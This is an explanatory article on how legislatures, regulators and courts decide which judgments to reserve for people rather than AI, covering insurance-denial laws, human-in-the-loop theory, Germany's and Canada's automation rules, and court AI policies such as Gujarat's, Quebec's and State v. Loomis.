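# How organizations decide which judgments to keep away from AI

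## What does it mean to keep a decision for people?

Courts, hospitals, insurers, employers and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort files, score risks, draft documents and recommend actions. Many work under written rules, called reservation rules, that keep certain decisions, or certain steps in a decision, for people. The alternative is delegation, in which an AI system's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. For example, a bank's policy might delegate approvals of small loans to software but reserve every refusal for a loan officer.

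A decision involves gathering the facts, summarizing them, recommending an outcome, choosing one, carrying it out and, if anyone objects, reviewing it. An organization can reserve any of these steps for people and leave the others to software. Two organizations can therefore both promise that "a human decides" and leave their staff with very different jobs.

### An insurer's refusal, step by step

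Health insurance in the United States is a good example because several states have recently passed detailed laws on it. Before paying for an operation or a drug, an insurer often checks whether the patient needs it, which is called prior authorization. Insurers run similar checks during and after treatment, and all of these checks together are called utilization review. An insurer can refuse to pay for a treatment it finds not "medically necessary". AI is already common in the industry. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF, cites a survey of 93 insurers in which 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks such as prior authorization and disease management.

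The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) requires a clinician to review the facts of a case as well as rule on it. Only a licensed clinician competent in the specific issues may determine medical necessity, and the clinician must do it "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. Another clause limits the evidence an insurer's software may use, but doesn't reserve any part of the decision for people. It requires the software to work from the patient's own clinical history and the circumstances the treating doctor describes, and bars it from basing its output solely on data about a group.

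The statute leaves open whether a clinician who reads a software-written summary of a long medical record has "reviewed" the history. The question matters because the choice of what to include in a summary determines much of what the reader can notice.

Texas legislators considered keeping AI out of recommendations as well as decisions, but passed a narrower ban. A Senate committee's version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* barred reviewers from using an automated system even to "suggest, recommend" or "assist in making" a refusal. Read plainly, that wording would have ruled out AI summaries too. The final text barred reviewers only from using such a system to "make, wholly or partly," the refusal. It is arguable whether "partly" covers a refusal that a clinician copies straight from an AI recommendation. The American Medical Association (AMA) notes that the law still permits AI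 for administrative support and fraud detection.

California prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), in force since June 2026, allows algorithms to process and approve requests, but insurers may not use them to refuse care on medical grounds without human review. A patient's request may therefore be approved without a person reviewing it.

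Legislators have also reserved for people some of the steps in carrying out a decision. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175* (2025) requires the medical director who made a refusal to sign the written notice. A California insurer must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, and may not cut off care already under way until the treating doctor has agreed on a plan for what follows. These duties attach a name to a refusal and make it slower to issue refusals in large numbers, though they don't change the reasoning behind them.

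The last step is review. Arizona patients can appeal within the insurer and then to an external, independent reviewer, according to an Arizona House of Representatives summary of an earlier version of the bill. This kind of appeal right works whether or not the insurer used AI to reach its first decision.

### The forms a rule can take

The bluntest way to keep a decision for people is to ban the use of AI for it. The Texas committee's draft came close to such a ban, and the earlier Arizona bill would have prohibited AI from denying claims on medical grounds. The provision Arizona enacted does not mention AI. It requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

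That makes Arizona's law a final-decision rule, which lets AI prepare a decision but requires a person to make it. Such rules vary a lot in strength. Iowa lets an algorithm do the initial review of a request but not serve as the sole basis for a refusal, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026), a trade-press roundup. An insurer could arguably satisfy a "sole basis" clause by adding almost any second basis, including a clinician's quick glance. Arizona's wording is stricter, but it requires a state of mind, which an inspector will find harder to check than a signature.

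A right to human review after an automated decision puts the burden on the affected person, because the decision stands unless they object. Reviewing only the contested cases takes less staff time, but it protects only those who learn of the decision, understand that they can challenge it and have the energy to do so.

With senior approval, a high-ranking person decides once whether a system may act alone within certain limits, and the system then handles individual cases. Armed forces use this approach for some autonomous weapons. The person is responsible for the choice of system and its limits, but may never see a particular case.

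### In the loop, on the loop

Engineers and soldiers distinguish between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop." A human is in the loop when nothing happens until a person initiates or approves it. For example, a clinician may have to approve each refusal before the letter goes out. If the system acts while a person watches and can stop it, the human is on the loop, like a supervisor who watches automatic refusals on a screen and can halt them.

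Neither label specifies how much the person can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points and takes an answer from an outside source, in this case the human. The paper counts the number of "real" queries, which are points where the human's answer can lead to at least two different outputs. Being able only to stop the program does not count.

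If the system puts no real queries to the human, the human is only a trivial monitor. If it puts one real query at the end, and the answer becomes the output, the human has what they call endpoint action. If there is more than one, perhaps with no limit fixed in advance, the human has an involved interaction with the system. Their example is a route planner. A driver who can only take or ignore a single suggested route is monitoring. A driver who chooses between the fastest, the most fuel-efficient and the most reliable route acts at the endpoint. A driver who types "I want to visit my sibling" and then answers questions about dates and luggage has an involved interaction, and may end up with advice to take the train.

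The scheme is awkward for insurers because it classes a clinician who can only release or block a refusal letter as a trivial monitor, although the usual definition counts her as in the loop. If she can approve, reduce or refuse the treatment, she acts at the endpoint. Chiodo and colleagues favor involved interaction because it gives people more chances to catch a mistake, but they accept that every added query makes the whole process harder to predict.

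Most final-decision rules assume that AI serves as decision support, meaning that it informs a person who then decides. They also assume that this person is able and willing to override the AI's recommendation. The main threat to the second assumption is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to question it. Experiments have found this bias in radiologists reading mammograms, among others.

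The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, no matter who has the final say. The EDPS wants organizations to treat a system as if it were operating on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

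### The idea before 2000

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made an early and uncompromising argument for keeping some decisions for people. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was startled by how readily people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments. But he argued, in a passage that Berry quotes in *The Limits of Computation*, that they "ought not be given such tasks". They might reach correct answers in some cases, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

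This argument holds even if computers do the job well. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reviewed the book harshly and saw nothing wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lose in the process. He feared that patients of a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects. He also repeated that he saw no way to bound the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. Better software is a reason to hand over a decision that was reserved only because software makes mistakes, but not a decision that was reserved for Weizenbaum's reasons.

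France put a reservation rule into law two years later. Article 2 of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of the law of January 6, 1978, barred courts from basing any decision that appraises human conduct, even in part, on an automated profile of the person. Administrative and private decisions that appraise conduct could not have such a profile as their *sole* basis (*seul fondement*, where the rule for courts says only *fondement*), so officials and companies could use it alongside something else. Article 3 added a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results. The rule for courts survives in amended wording, and a ministerial answer of December 2019, reprinted in *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022), described it as the main guarantee against fully algorithmic justice.

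Few countries followed until the European Community adopted its data protection directive in 1995. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. The right applied only if the decision had legal or otherwise significant effects and the processing evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, counted a decision as solely automated if no person exercised real influence over it, even if someone signed it without actively assessing it. On a stricter reading, the article would have covered nothing, because people write the programs that make the decisions.

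The European Commission, which drafted the directive, had given two reasons. In 1990 it wanted people to keep some influence over decisions about them, and worried about institutions judging them by a "data shadow" alone. By 1992 it had added that a machine's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it, a tendency now called automation bias. The Commission accepted that a lender could grant loans on an automatic score, but wanted safeguards for refusals, such as a "flesh and blood" study of the case before the final decision. Washington's legislators made much the same distinction 34 years later.

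Bygrave admired the principle but had doubts about the article itself. The article created a right, so a country could allow automated decisions until somebody objected, as Norway did, or prohibit them, as Belgium did. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorized by law. After a successful objection, the organization had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it failed if any one of its conditions was not met. The article's successor is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*.

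### Who writes the rules, and whom they bind

Rules written by legislatures carry the strictest penalties. A California health plan that willfully breaks the 2024 law commits a crime, and the state regulator can impose a penalty for each failure. Regulators also make rules under laws they already administer. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run branch of the federal insurance program for older Americans, a health care professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity.

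Weaker measures, such as guidance, are also common. In 2023 the national association of state insurance commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, and by April 2026 at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it, according to KFF. The bulletin gets its force mostly from existing insurance law, which the commissioners say covers decisions made with AI. They also ask insurers for internal controls.

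Professional and international bodies usually write codes. The International Labour Organization's 1997 code on workers' data includes the principle that decisions about a worker should not be based solely on automated processing, but an employer can ignore it unless a law or contract adopts it. A medical association's guidance is similar, although a licensing board or court may treat it as evidence of good practice. Individual organizations can also make their own commitments. In 2025, many American insurers made a voluntary pledge to have medical professionals review clinical refusals of prior authorization.

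Even a severe penalty doesn't help people whom the rule doesn't cover. Federal law generally exempts employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance law, and most Americans with insurance through work belong to such a plan. They are protected by a federal duty of "full and fair" review, but regulators have not yet interpreted that duty for AI. The Department of Labor has nonetheless brought a case under the existing claims rules against a large plan administrator, alleging that it refused claims automatically and in bulk without evaluating them individually. The case ended in a settlement and a fund to compensate the patients.

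## What reasons do institutions give for keeping a decision?

Washington State lets insurers' software approve care but not refuse it, probably because a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. The size of the stakes is one of seven reasons that recur in rules reserving decisions for people and in the debate about those rules. The other six are that a mistake would be hard to undo, the decision calls for discretion or a value judgment, someone has to answer for it, people deserve a human judge, they deserve an explanation, and nobody yet trusts the software.

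Staff can't apply a reason until someone turns it into a procedure. Germany, Canada and the organization that advises American state courts have each written a general rule that does this, but the rules are not all based on the same reason.

### Germany's test: discretion

Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act, reprinted in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets authorities fully automate a decision if a legal provision permits it and the case involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor latitude in assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). The section took effect on January 1, 2017. Ludwigs and Velling recount that it came with a law that modernized tax procedure.

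*Ermessen*, or discretion, is the freedom the law gives an official to choose what to do once a case meets the legal conditions. Statutes usually signal it with the word "may". *Beurteilungsspielraum*, or margin of assessment, is the freedom to judge whether the case meets those conditions, as when examiners grade an essay and a court declines to regrade it.

Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* gives the kind of permission that section 35a requires. It lets regional broadcasters issue notices about the broadcasting fee without human involvement, again only where there is no discretion and no margin of assessment. Households pay a flat fee, so there is usually little to judge. A draft in the Austrian Parliament would also introduce fully automated written decisions, both in ordinary procedure and in administrative penal cases.

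The German test is easy to apply because a lawyer can tell from the statute whether a decision qualifies, without measuring how good the software is. But the test covers only full automation, so an official can still sign a discretionary decision that software has drafted. It also doesn't account for disputed facts. A statute may dictate what happens to a couple's benefits but still leave a caseworker to judge whether two people are a couple. And a legislature that wants more automation can remove an official's discretion by changing "may" to "must" in the statute.

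A textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, gives a practical reason for discretion. Nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant, and a person can notice when a rule is defeating its own purpose. In the chapter's example, an assessor was filling in a form that would determine whether a sick person qualified for a caregiver. The form asked about foot problems, and the assessor entered none because the person was an amputee.

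That failure came from a fixed form. A language model that also read the assessor's notes might well have caught it, so this argument for discretion weakens as software gets better at handling information that nobody planned for. Better software doesn't weaken the German rule in the same way, because that rule depends on whom the law has authorized to choose.

### Canada's test: a score

Canada's federal government first considers a decision's impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when software only helps and an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid it by adding an officer's signature.

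Before a system goes live, the department fills in a questionnaire. The 2026 version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The department's share of those points puts the system in one of four levels:

| Level | Share of points | Typical effects | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Software may decide alone |
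| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | Software may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

The last column follows the directive's 2023 text, and the 2026 tool still ties the extent of human involvement to the level. At the upper two levels, the directive also requires a person to intervene at specific points in the process. A senior official must approve the operation of a level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve the operation of a level IV system.

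Discretion rules out full automation in Germany, but in Canada it is one of many scored questions. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a project on employment insurance backlogs, the project received three points for replacing a decision that a human would otherwise make. It received none for judgment or discretion, because the department answered that the decisions required neither. It received one point because the effects were reversible and another because they were likely to be brief. A second employment insurance system, in another of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, scored 30 points in total, which put it in level I.

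The questions about the decision and its impact carry at most 60 points, or 36% of the total. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them would therefore reach only level II, which doesn't require a person to make the decision, if it scored zero on everything else. A real system that dangerous would be unlikely to score zero elsewhere, but the result still depends heavily on the other questions. Those about data are worth 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact.

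A department can also remove the need for a human decision-maker by managing the system well. If it earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation steps such as consultation, data quality checks and privacy protection, it deducts 15% from the system's risk score. A system with 95 risk points would be in level III, at 56%. After the deduction it would have about 81 points, or 48%, and software could decide alone. The deduction makes sense if the human is there to catch errors that better data would prevent, but it makes little sense if people facing grave decisions deserve a human judge.

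The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know how to answer a question. Uncertainty about a system can therefore make a human decision less likely, when caution would call for the opposite. But departments must publish their results and update them when a system changes, so outsiders can at least see and dispute the answers.

### The American courts' test: four tiers

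The National Center for State Courts, which supports state courts across the United States, sorts uses of AI by their potential to violate constitutional rights. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation of AI in court, summarizes the tiers as follows:

| Risk | Example tasks | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Drafting emails, summarizing meeting notes | Supervise |
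| Moderate | Drafting opinions, legal research | Actively check accuracy |
| High | Pretrial risk assessment, sentencing recommendations | Review and make the final decision |
| Unacceptable | Automated decisions about incarceration, family relations or health | Not use AI |

The top two tiers both cover incarceration. AI may recommend a prison term under the lower of the two, but the highest tier bans it from imposing one. In effect, both tiers apply the same rule that AI may not make the final decision.

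The framework's rating of opinion drafting as a moderate risk, mainly because of concerns about accuracy, is more debatable. An opinion contains the court's reasons, and some judges test their reasons by trying to write them down. A judge who checks every citation in an AI draft has addressed the accuracy problem but may still have skipped that part of judging.

### Do high stakes favor a person?

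Canada and the National Center both expect people to do more as the stakes rise. The EDPS (2026) also recommends, in a checklist on human intervention, that oversight be proportionate to the risk, with more formal and "fail-safe" processes where people's rights are in serious danger.

High stakes are a good reason for care, but they don't by themselves show that a person should decide. Suppose that the AI errs at rate *a* and a person at rate *h*, that each error does the same harm *L*, and that involving the person costs *c* per case in time and delay. If avoiding errors is the only aim, it is worth keeping the decision for the person only when

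(*a* − *h*) × *L* > *c*.

High stakes strengthen the case for whichever decision-maker errs less, and that may be the AI. If the AI errs in 4% of cases, a person errs in 3%, and human review costs $50 per case, the person is worth having once a mistake costs more than $5,000. If the error rates are reversed, using the person increases the expected losses from mistakes, and the increase grows with the cost of a mistake.

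Delay can also cause large losses. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of stock trading, where algorithms act within millionths of a second. Regulators could require a human to approve every trade, but trading firms would then lose most of what they gain from speed.

The formula leaves out scale, which is the best argument for worrying more about software. An official who misunderstands a rule gets a few hundred cases wrong, while software with the same misunderstanding gets every case wrong. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that bias does less harm when it is inconsistent, because the same people don't lose every time. Over about twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on evidence from flawed software, an example the textbook chapter also cites. But people made the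 final decision in each trial, so a rule reserving that decision for people would have changed nothing unless it had also led someone to question the evidence.

An error in an irreversible decision does more harm because no one can correct it later. That is a good reason to slow down and get a second opinion, although the second opinion could come from a different AI system. People can also easily overestimate how reversible a decision is. An agency can repay a month of wrongly withheld benefits, but the repayment won't get back the apartment a tenant lost in the meantime.

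### Questions of fact and questions of value

Perhaps the kind of question matters more than the stakes. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes decisions based on facts from decisions based on judgment. Whether a tumor is cancerous is a question of fact, and he would take the more accurate diagnostician, human or not. He expects AI to follow the path of chess computers, which first lost to people, then did best when paired with them, and now win alone. But the right immigration policy depends on what a society values, so he thinks such questions will probably stay with people.

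Many official decisions contain both kinds of question. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant has to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date, which is a question of fact about the future, and how likely that must be to justify jail is a question of value. "Medical necessity" also depends on both how much a drug will help and how much help is enough to be worth paying for. Schneier's distinction is appealing, but it therefore works better for separating the steps within a decision than for separating whole decisions.

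A factual prediction can also take the place of a value judgment. Solove and Matsumi point out that an algorithm may predict whether an offender will commit another crime but cannot settle how much that should count in the sentence. A judge who sees a precise risk score may give it more weight than she would have chosen in the abstract. They add that whether someone committed a crime has a correct answer, but the right length of a sentence depends on one's theory of punishment. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for a sentencing algorithm to be "accurate".

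Predictions of reoffending are hard to check. The chance that someone reoffends depends partly on what happens in prison and after release, and therefore on the sentence itself. If a court jails a man because a tool rates him as dangerous, nobody learns whether he would have reoffended if he had stayed free.

Readers of Schneier's blog raised further objections. One asked whether the claim was that humans are better at moral questions or only that society should be cautious about them. The question is fair because the first claim can be tested and might be false. Another reader noted that people's moral answers can depend on whether they have had lunch. Research gives this complaint some support. Crootof and colleagues cite a finding that juvenile court judges gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. The same reader suggested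 that once a society has decided how to combine its members' values, AI might find the best policy more easily than people could.

Deciding how to combine people's values is itself a major value judgment. Schneier proposes that people work out the rules, while machines apply them and send back the hard cases. This would let people make the value judgments without deciding every case. Under Germany's section 35a, the legislature similarly makes the value judgments when it writes a statute that leaves no discretion, and software can then apply it.

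Solove and Matsumi argue that machines "currently" cannot incorporate emotion, morality or value judgments, but much of their evidence concerns statistical risk scores. Language models can now set out competing values and argue for a balance between them, often as well as a busy official would. The stronger argument today is that skill at moral reasoning doesn't give a person or a machine the authority to choose between conflicting values. Judges and ministers get that authority from voters, legislatures and appointment procedures.

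### Explanation, responsibility and respect

People who lose a job, a benefit or their freedom usually want to know why. Canada's directive treats explaining a decision and having a human make it as separate requirements. At the higher levels, a department must give clients a meaningful explanation of a refusal and also have a person make the final decision. Crootof and colleagues describe a lawsuit in Houston, Texas, that was also about disclosure. Schools there rated teachers with a secret algorithm, and the teachers successfully argued that they could not challenge scores whose basis nobody would reveal. Publishing the method would have resolved much of that complaint without changing who decided.

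People do not always give their true reasons either. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, quoted in the textbook chapter, argues that institutions demand reasons from officials "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". The affected person can then check and dispute those reasons. If software can give reasons that are equally open to challenge, the need for an explanation is no longer an argument for having a person decide.

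Crootof and colleagues also identify a legal motive, which agencies are unlikely to list among their official reasons. American courts have struck down algorithmic decisions for lack of fair procedure, and such challenges are harder to win when a person is involved. Government agencies therefore have a strong incentive to involve someone, whether or not that person improves the decisions.

Responsibility is a better argument for keeping a decision with a named person. Software tends to spread responsibility among the vendor that built the system, the agency that bought it and the contractor that entered the data, so the decision seems to come from no one. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that people can dispute a decision more effectively when an identifiable person made it. But a company can also accept responsibility directly. The maker of IDx-DR, a system that diagnoses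 eye disease without a clinician, carries medical malpractice insurance for this purpose. Insurance can compensate a patient, but for some decisions people want someone responsible who can apologize, resign or lose a license.

The argument from dignity is the hardest to test. A person who can explain her circumstances to someone with the power to respond is treated with a kind of respect that she doesn't get from filling in a form. The textbook chapter suggests that removing people from the process may make those affected feel that the institution doesn't think they are worth hearing. This matters to the institution too, because people resist decisions they regard as illegitimate, sometimes in court.

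However, the alternative to AI is often a bureaucracy, which the same chapter concedes can be as capricious and inscrutable as an individual and "far more dehumanizing". A clerk who rejects forty applications in a morning shows the applicants little respect, and a prejudiced official shows them even less. If dignity is the reason for keeping a decision, the rule should give people a chance to be heard by the person who decides. Most final-decision rules don't require that, and the person who decides may never meet or speak to the one affected.

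### Is there a right to a human decision?

In his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered whether these arguments support a general right to a human decision. He examined several possible grounds, including accuracy and the interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and concluded that none does. He preferred an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Huq did accept, in a line that Solove and Matsumi quote, that "machine decisions are not presently appropriate for decisions with ethical or normative components". The word "presently" ties this limit to the current state of technology, so it could expire as the technology changes.

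Solove and Matsumi are more skeptical of delegation and dispute two arguments for it. The "Awful Human Argument" is that people decide so badly that machines would be an improvement. The law professor Cass Sunstein, for instance, praises algorithms for eliminating "noise", the unwanted variation in how people judge similar cases. The "Better Together Argument" is that people decide better with a machine's help. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on a version of it when it let a judge use a risk score at sentencing, reasoning that the score gave the judge "more complete information".

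They reply to the first argument that machines make a different kind of decision. Software gives more weight to what can be counted, such as test scores and arrests, than to things like remorse or an unusual life story. A college that admitted students by grades and scores alone would be consistent, but it would probably miss some of the people it most wanted. They add that inconsistency may reflect real disagreement about values. This point seems weaker. If two identical applicants get different answers because their files went to different officials, the rejected one has a legitimate complaint, even if society disagrees about values.

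Their reply to the second argument is mostly empirical. They say that people defer to algorithms, overlook their errors and depart from their advice at the wrong times. If so, this undermines rules that give people the final decision as much as it does delegation, since those rules depend on people using a machine's advice well.

Much of the disagreement is about what a person is supposed to add to a decision. If the person is there to make it more accurate, Huq's position is hard to reject, because a well-calibrated machine would give people what they are entitled to. But a better machine would not remove the need for a person whose role is to show respect or to exercise the authority to choose between values.

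### Dividing the work by who is better at it

Many rule designers try to avoid philosophical arguments by giving each task to whichever does it better, people or machines. The idea goes back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better in air traffic control. He judged machines better at routine and repetitive work and people better at improvising. Engineers later called such lists "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

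Crootof and colleagues call this approach a trap. They accept that people and machines have different strengths, but they object that a person working with a machine forms a new system with its own problems. That system can combine human flexibility with algorithmic speed and consistency, but it can just as easily be one where the person slows the machine down, the person's bias makes the results less consistent, or the machine moves too fast for anyone to think. Adding a person because people are good at spotting odd cases achieves little if that person has to approve a hundred ordinary cases an hour.

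The lists also go out of date. Crootof and colleagues wrote in 2023 that even the most advanced AI quickly fails when a task or its context changes slightly. That was a reasonable summary of many systems then, but it badly understates what current models can do. An institution that keeps a decision because of an item on such a list should expect to revisit that choice often.

The three take no common position on which decisions to delegate, partly because "we generally can't agree with each other", as they write in a footnote. They advise lawmakers to specify what role the person should serve. Their nine possible roles include correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity, bearing responsibility and adding friction. These roles call for different working conditions. Someone who is there to catch errors needs time, evidence and information about the case that doesn't come only from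 the machine. Someone who is there to show respect needs to hear from the person affected. Adding friction requires only that the process be slow.

### Would the reason survive a perfect machine?

Weizenbaum's objection to machine judges would apply even if they made no mistakes. The reasons above can be sorted by whether they, too, would still apply if AI made no errors.

| Reason | Does it help predict AI error? | Would it hold if AI never erred? |
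|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the tool | Yes, if the doubt comes from tests on similar cases | No |
| Need for discretion | Partly, since unforeseen facts can defeat fixed rules | Yes, where the law gives the choice to an official |
| Value judgment | Not reliably, since there may be no agreed right answer | Yes |
| High stakes | No, they raise the cost of an error | Not as protection against error |
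| Irreversibility | No, it prevents later correction | Not as protection against error |
| Explanation | No, though reasons make errors easier to find | Yes, but software might provide it |
| Responsibility | No | In part, since someone must still answer for the choice of aims |
| Dignity and legitimacy | No | Yes |

Of the reasons institutions give, only doubt about the tool and, to some extent, the need for discretion help identify the cases that AI is likely to get wrong. Canada's levels and the American court tiers depend mainly on how bad an error would be. Such rules may still be sensible, but the decisions they reserve for people are not necessarily the ones people make better than software.

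Stakes may also matter apart from the risk of mistakes. Even if software were flawless in both cases, many people would feel that a court owes a defendant a human judge before a long prison term, but not before a parking fine. In that case the underlying reason for keeping the decision human is dignity, and the stakes determine how much respect the institution owes.

Concern about error can also be a reason to keep people out of a decision. The law professor Orly Lobel argues that the law should sometimes forbid human involvement in an automated decision, where it would bring back error and bias. Crootof and colleagues, who cite her, knew of no such ban in 2023. An institution that gives accuracy as its only reason for keeping a decision has no principled objection to such a ban.

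## Which decisions do courts keep for judges?

Almost every court that has written rules on AI keeps the outcome of a case for a judge. Courts differ over the work that leads up to it, such as finding the law, summarizing the evidence and writing the reasons. Judges already share this work with law clerks, who research legal points and often write first drafts, which the judge revises as much or as little as she thinks fit. A court that regulates AI therefore has to decide which parts of judging a judge may delegate, and whether she may delegate them to software.

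### How far back a ban can reach

In April 2026, the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, issued one of the strictest court policies on AI. The policy bars judges from using AI, "directly or indirectly", to interpret facts, weigh arguments, apply the law or decide bail, sentences and judgments (Prasad, 2026, *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*). Each judge is personally responsible for every order in her name. A breach counts as misconduct and can lead to disciplinary proceedings, in addition to any civil or criminal liability.

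The policy permits much of what the ban would otherwise cover. Judges may use AI to find precedents, help interpret statutes and extract a precedent's *ratio decidendi*, the legal principle on which the decision rests, as long as they verify the results. They may also have it generate an outline for a judgment, which they must then review and rewrite.

Lawyers can argue for days over the *ratio* of an important case. A judge who accepts an AI's version of it has let the AI help apply the law, at least indirectly. An outline also determines which issues the judgment takes up and in what order. A disciplinary body would presumably treat the specific permissions as exceptions to the general ban, but a cautious judge can't be sure.

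Morocco's judicial council has also limited AI to preparatory work, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le CSPJ encadre l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle par les juges* (2026). The same difficulty arises here, because whoever prepares a case has some influence on its outcome.

Quebec's courts let judges use AI for much less of the preparation. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) describes the courts' joint guidelines of September 2026. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do some administrative work, and to find information within sources they specify. They may not use it if doing so "has the effect or purpose" of determining the outcome, assessing credibility, interpreting disputed facts or formulating reasons.

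The word "effect" makes the Quebec test stricter than one based on purpose alone. A judge might ask for a summary of the testimony only to save time, but the summary could still influence her view of who was lying. Under the test, her purpose would not excuse that influence. But she has to apply the test herself, and people are poor at noticing what has influenced them.

Under the Quebec guidelines, judges also should not give AI tools draft judgments or notes about ongoing cases, partly because the courts have not yet approved a secure tool of their own. A judge may therefore use AI to polish her own prose, but not her draft judgments.

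### AI as one basis among several

The Philippine Supreme Court set a looser limit on decisions. Its February 2026 framework prohibits courts from using AI output as the sole basis for a decision, according to the Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary*. That limit is as easy to satisfy as Iowa's "sole basis" rule for insurers.

The Philippine framework is much stricter about which tools judges may use and what they must disclose. Nobody in the judiciary may use an AI tool until the full Supreme Court approves it, and the court plans to start with pilots. Staff must disclose which tool they used, what they used it for and how much human oversight there was. The Philippine rules rely more on approval and disclosure than Gujarat's, which focus on the kind of task. Disclosure has the advantage that outsiders can check it, at least when people comply.

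American courts have had a similar limit since *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin case about risk scores. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. He was scored as high risk, and the judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, the scores came from data about groups, and the tool took his sex into account.

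The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may treat a score as one consideration when, for example, setting the conditions of probation. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report that contains the scores must carry written warnings, including one that studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

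What a score may contribute under this rule is unclear. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. If so, the scores made no difference to Loomis. There is little point in showing a judge a score that is never allowed to make a difference, but if a score is allowed to tip a close case, it determines the result in that case.

Requiring independent support doesn't resolve the problem, because the other facts of a case often support a wide range of sentences. Suppose a man's record and offense would justify anything from two to five years. A judge who was leaning toward three sees a high score and settles on five. She can truthfully list other factors that support five years, and an appeal court couldn't tell from her reasons that the score added two years.

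Rules adopted by Brazil's National Council of Justice in 2025 prohibit courts from using AI to predict, from people's traits or behavior, whether they will offend, and then relying on the prediction in a decision. The ban resembles France's 1978 rule on automated profiles. It is easier to enforce than a limit on how much weight judges may give a prediction, but it also deprives them of any information the prediction would have provided.

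### Courts that rely on the judge's own discretion

Judges in England and Wales have guidance on AI that bans few uses outright. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarizing long texts, writing presentations and handling email as potentially useful. It doesn't recommend AI for legal analysis or for research that the judge can't verify independently. The stated reason is that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This reason is based on the tools available at the time and should cease to apply as they improve.

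Under the guidance, judges also "must always read the underlying documents", however good the tools are. An English judge who reads only a summary of the evidence has clearly broken this rule, whereas California's law on insurance refusals doesn't make clear whether clinicians may rely on a summary alone.

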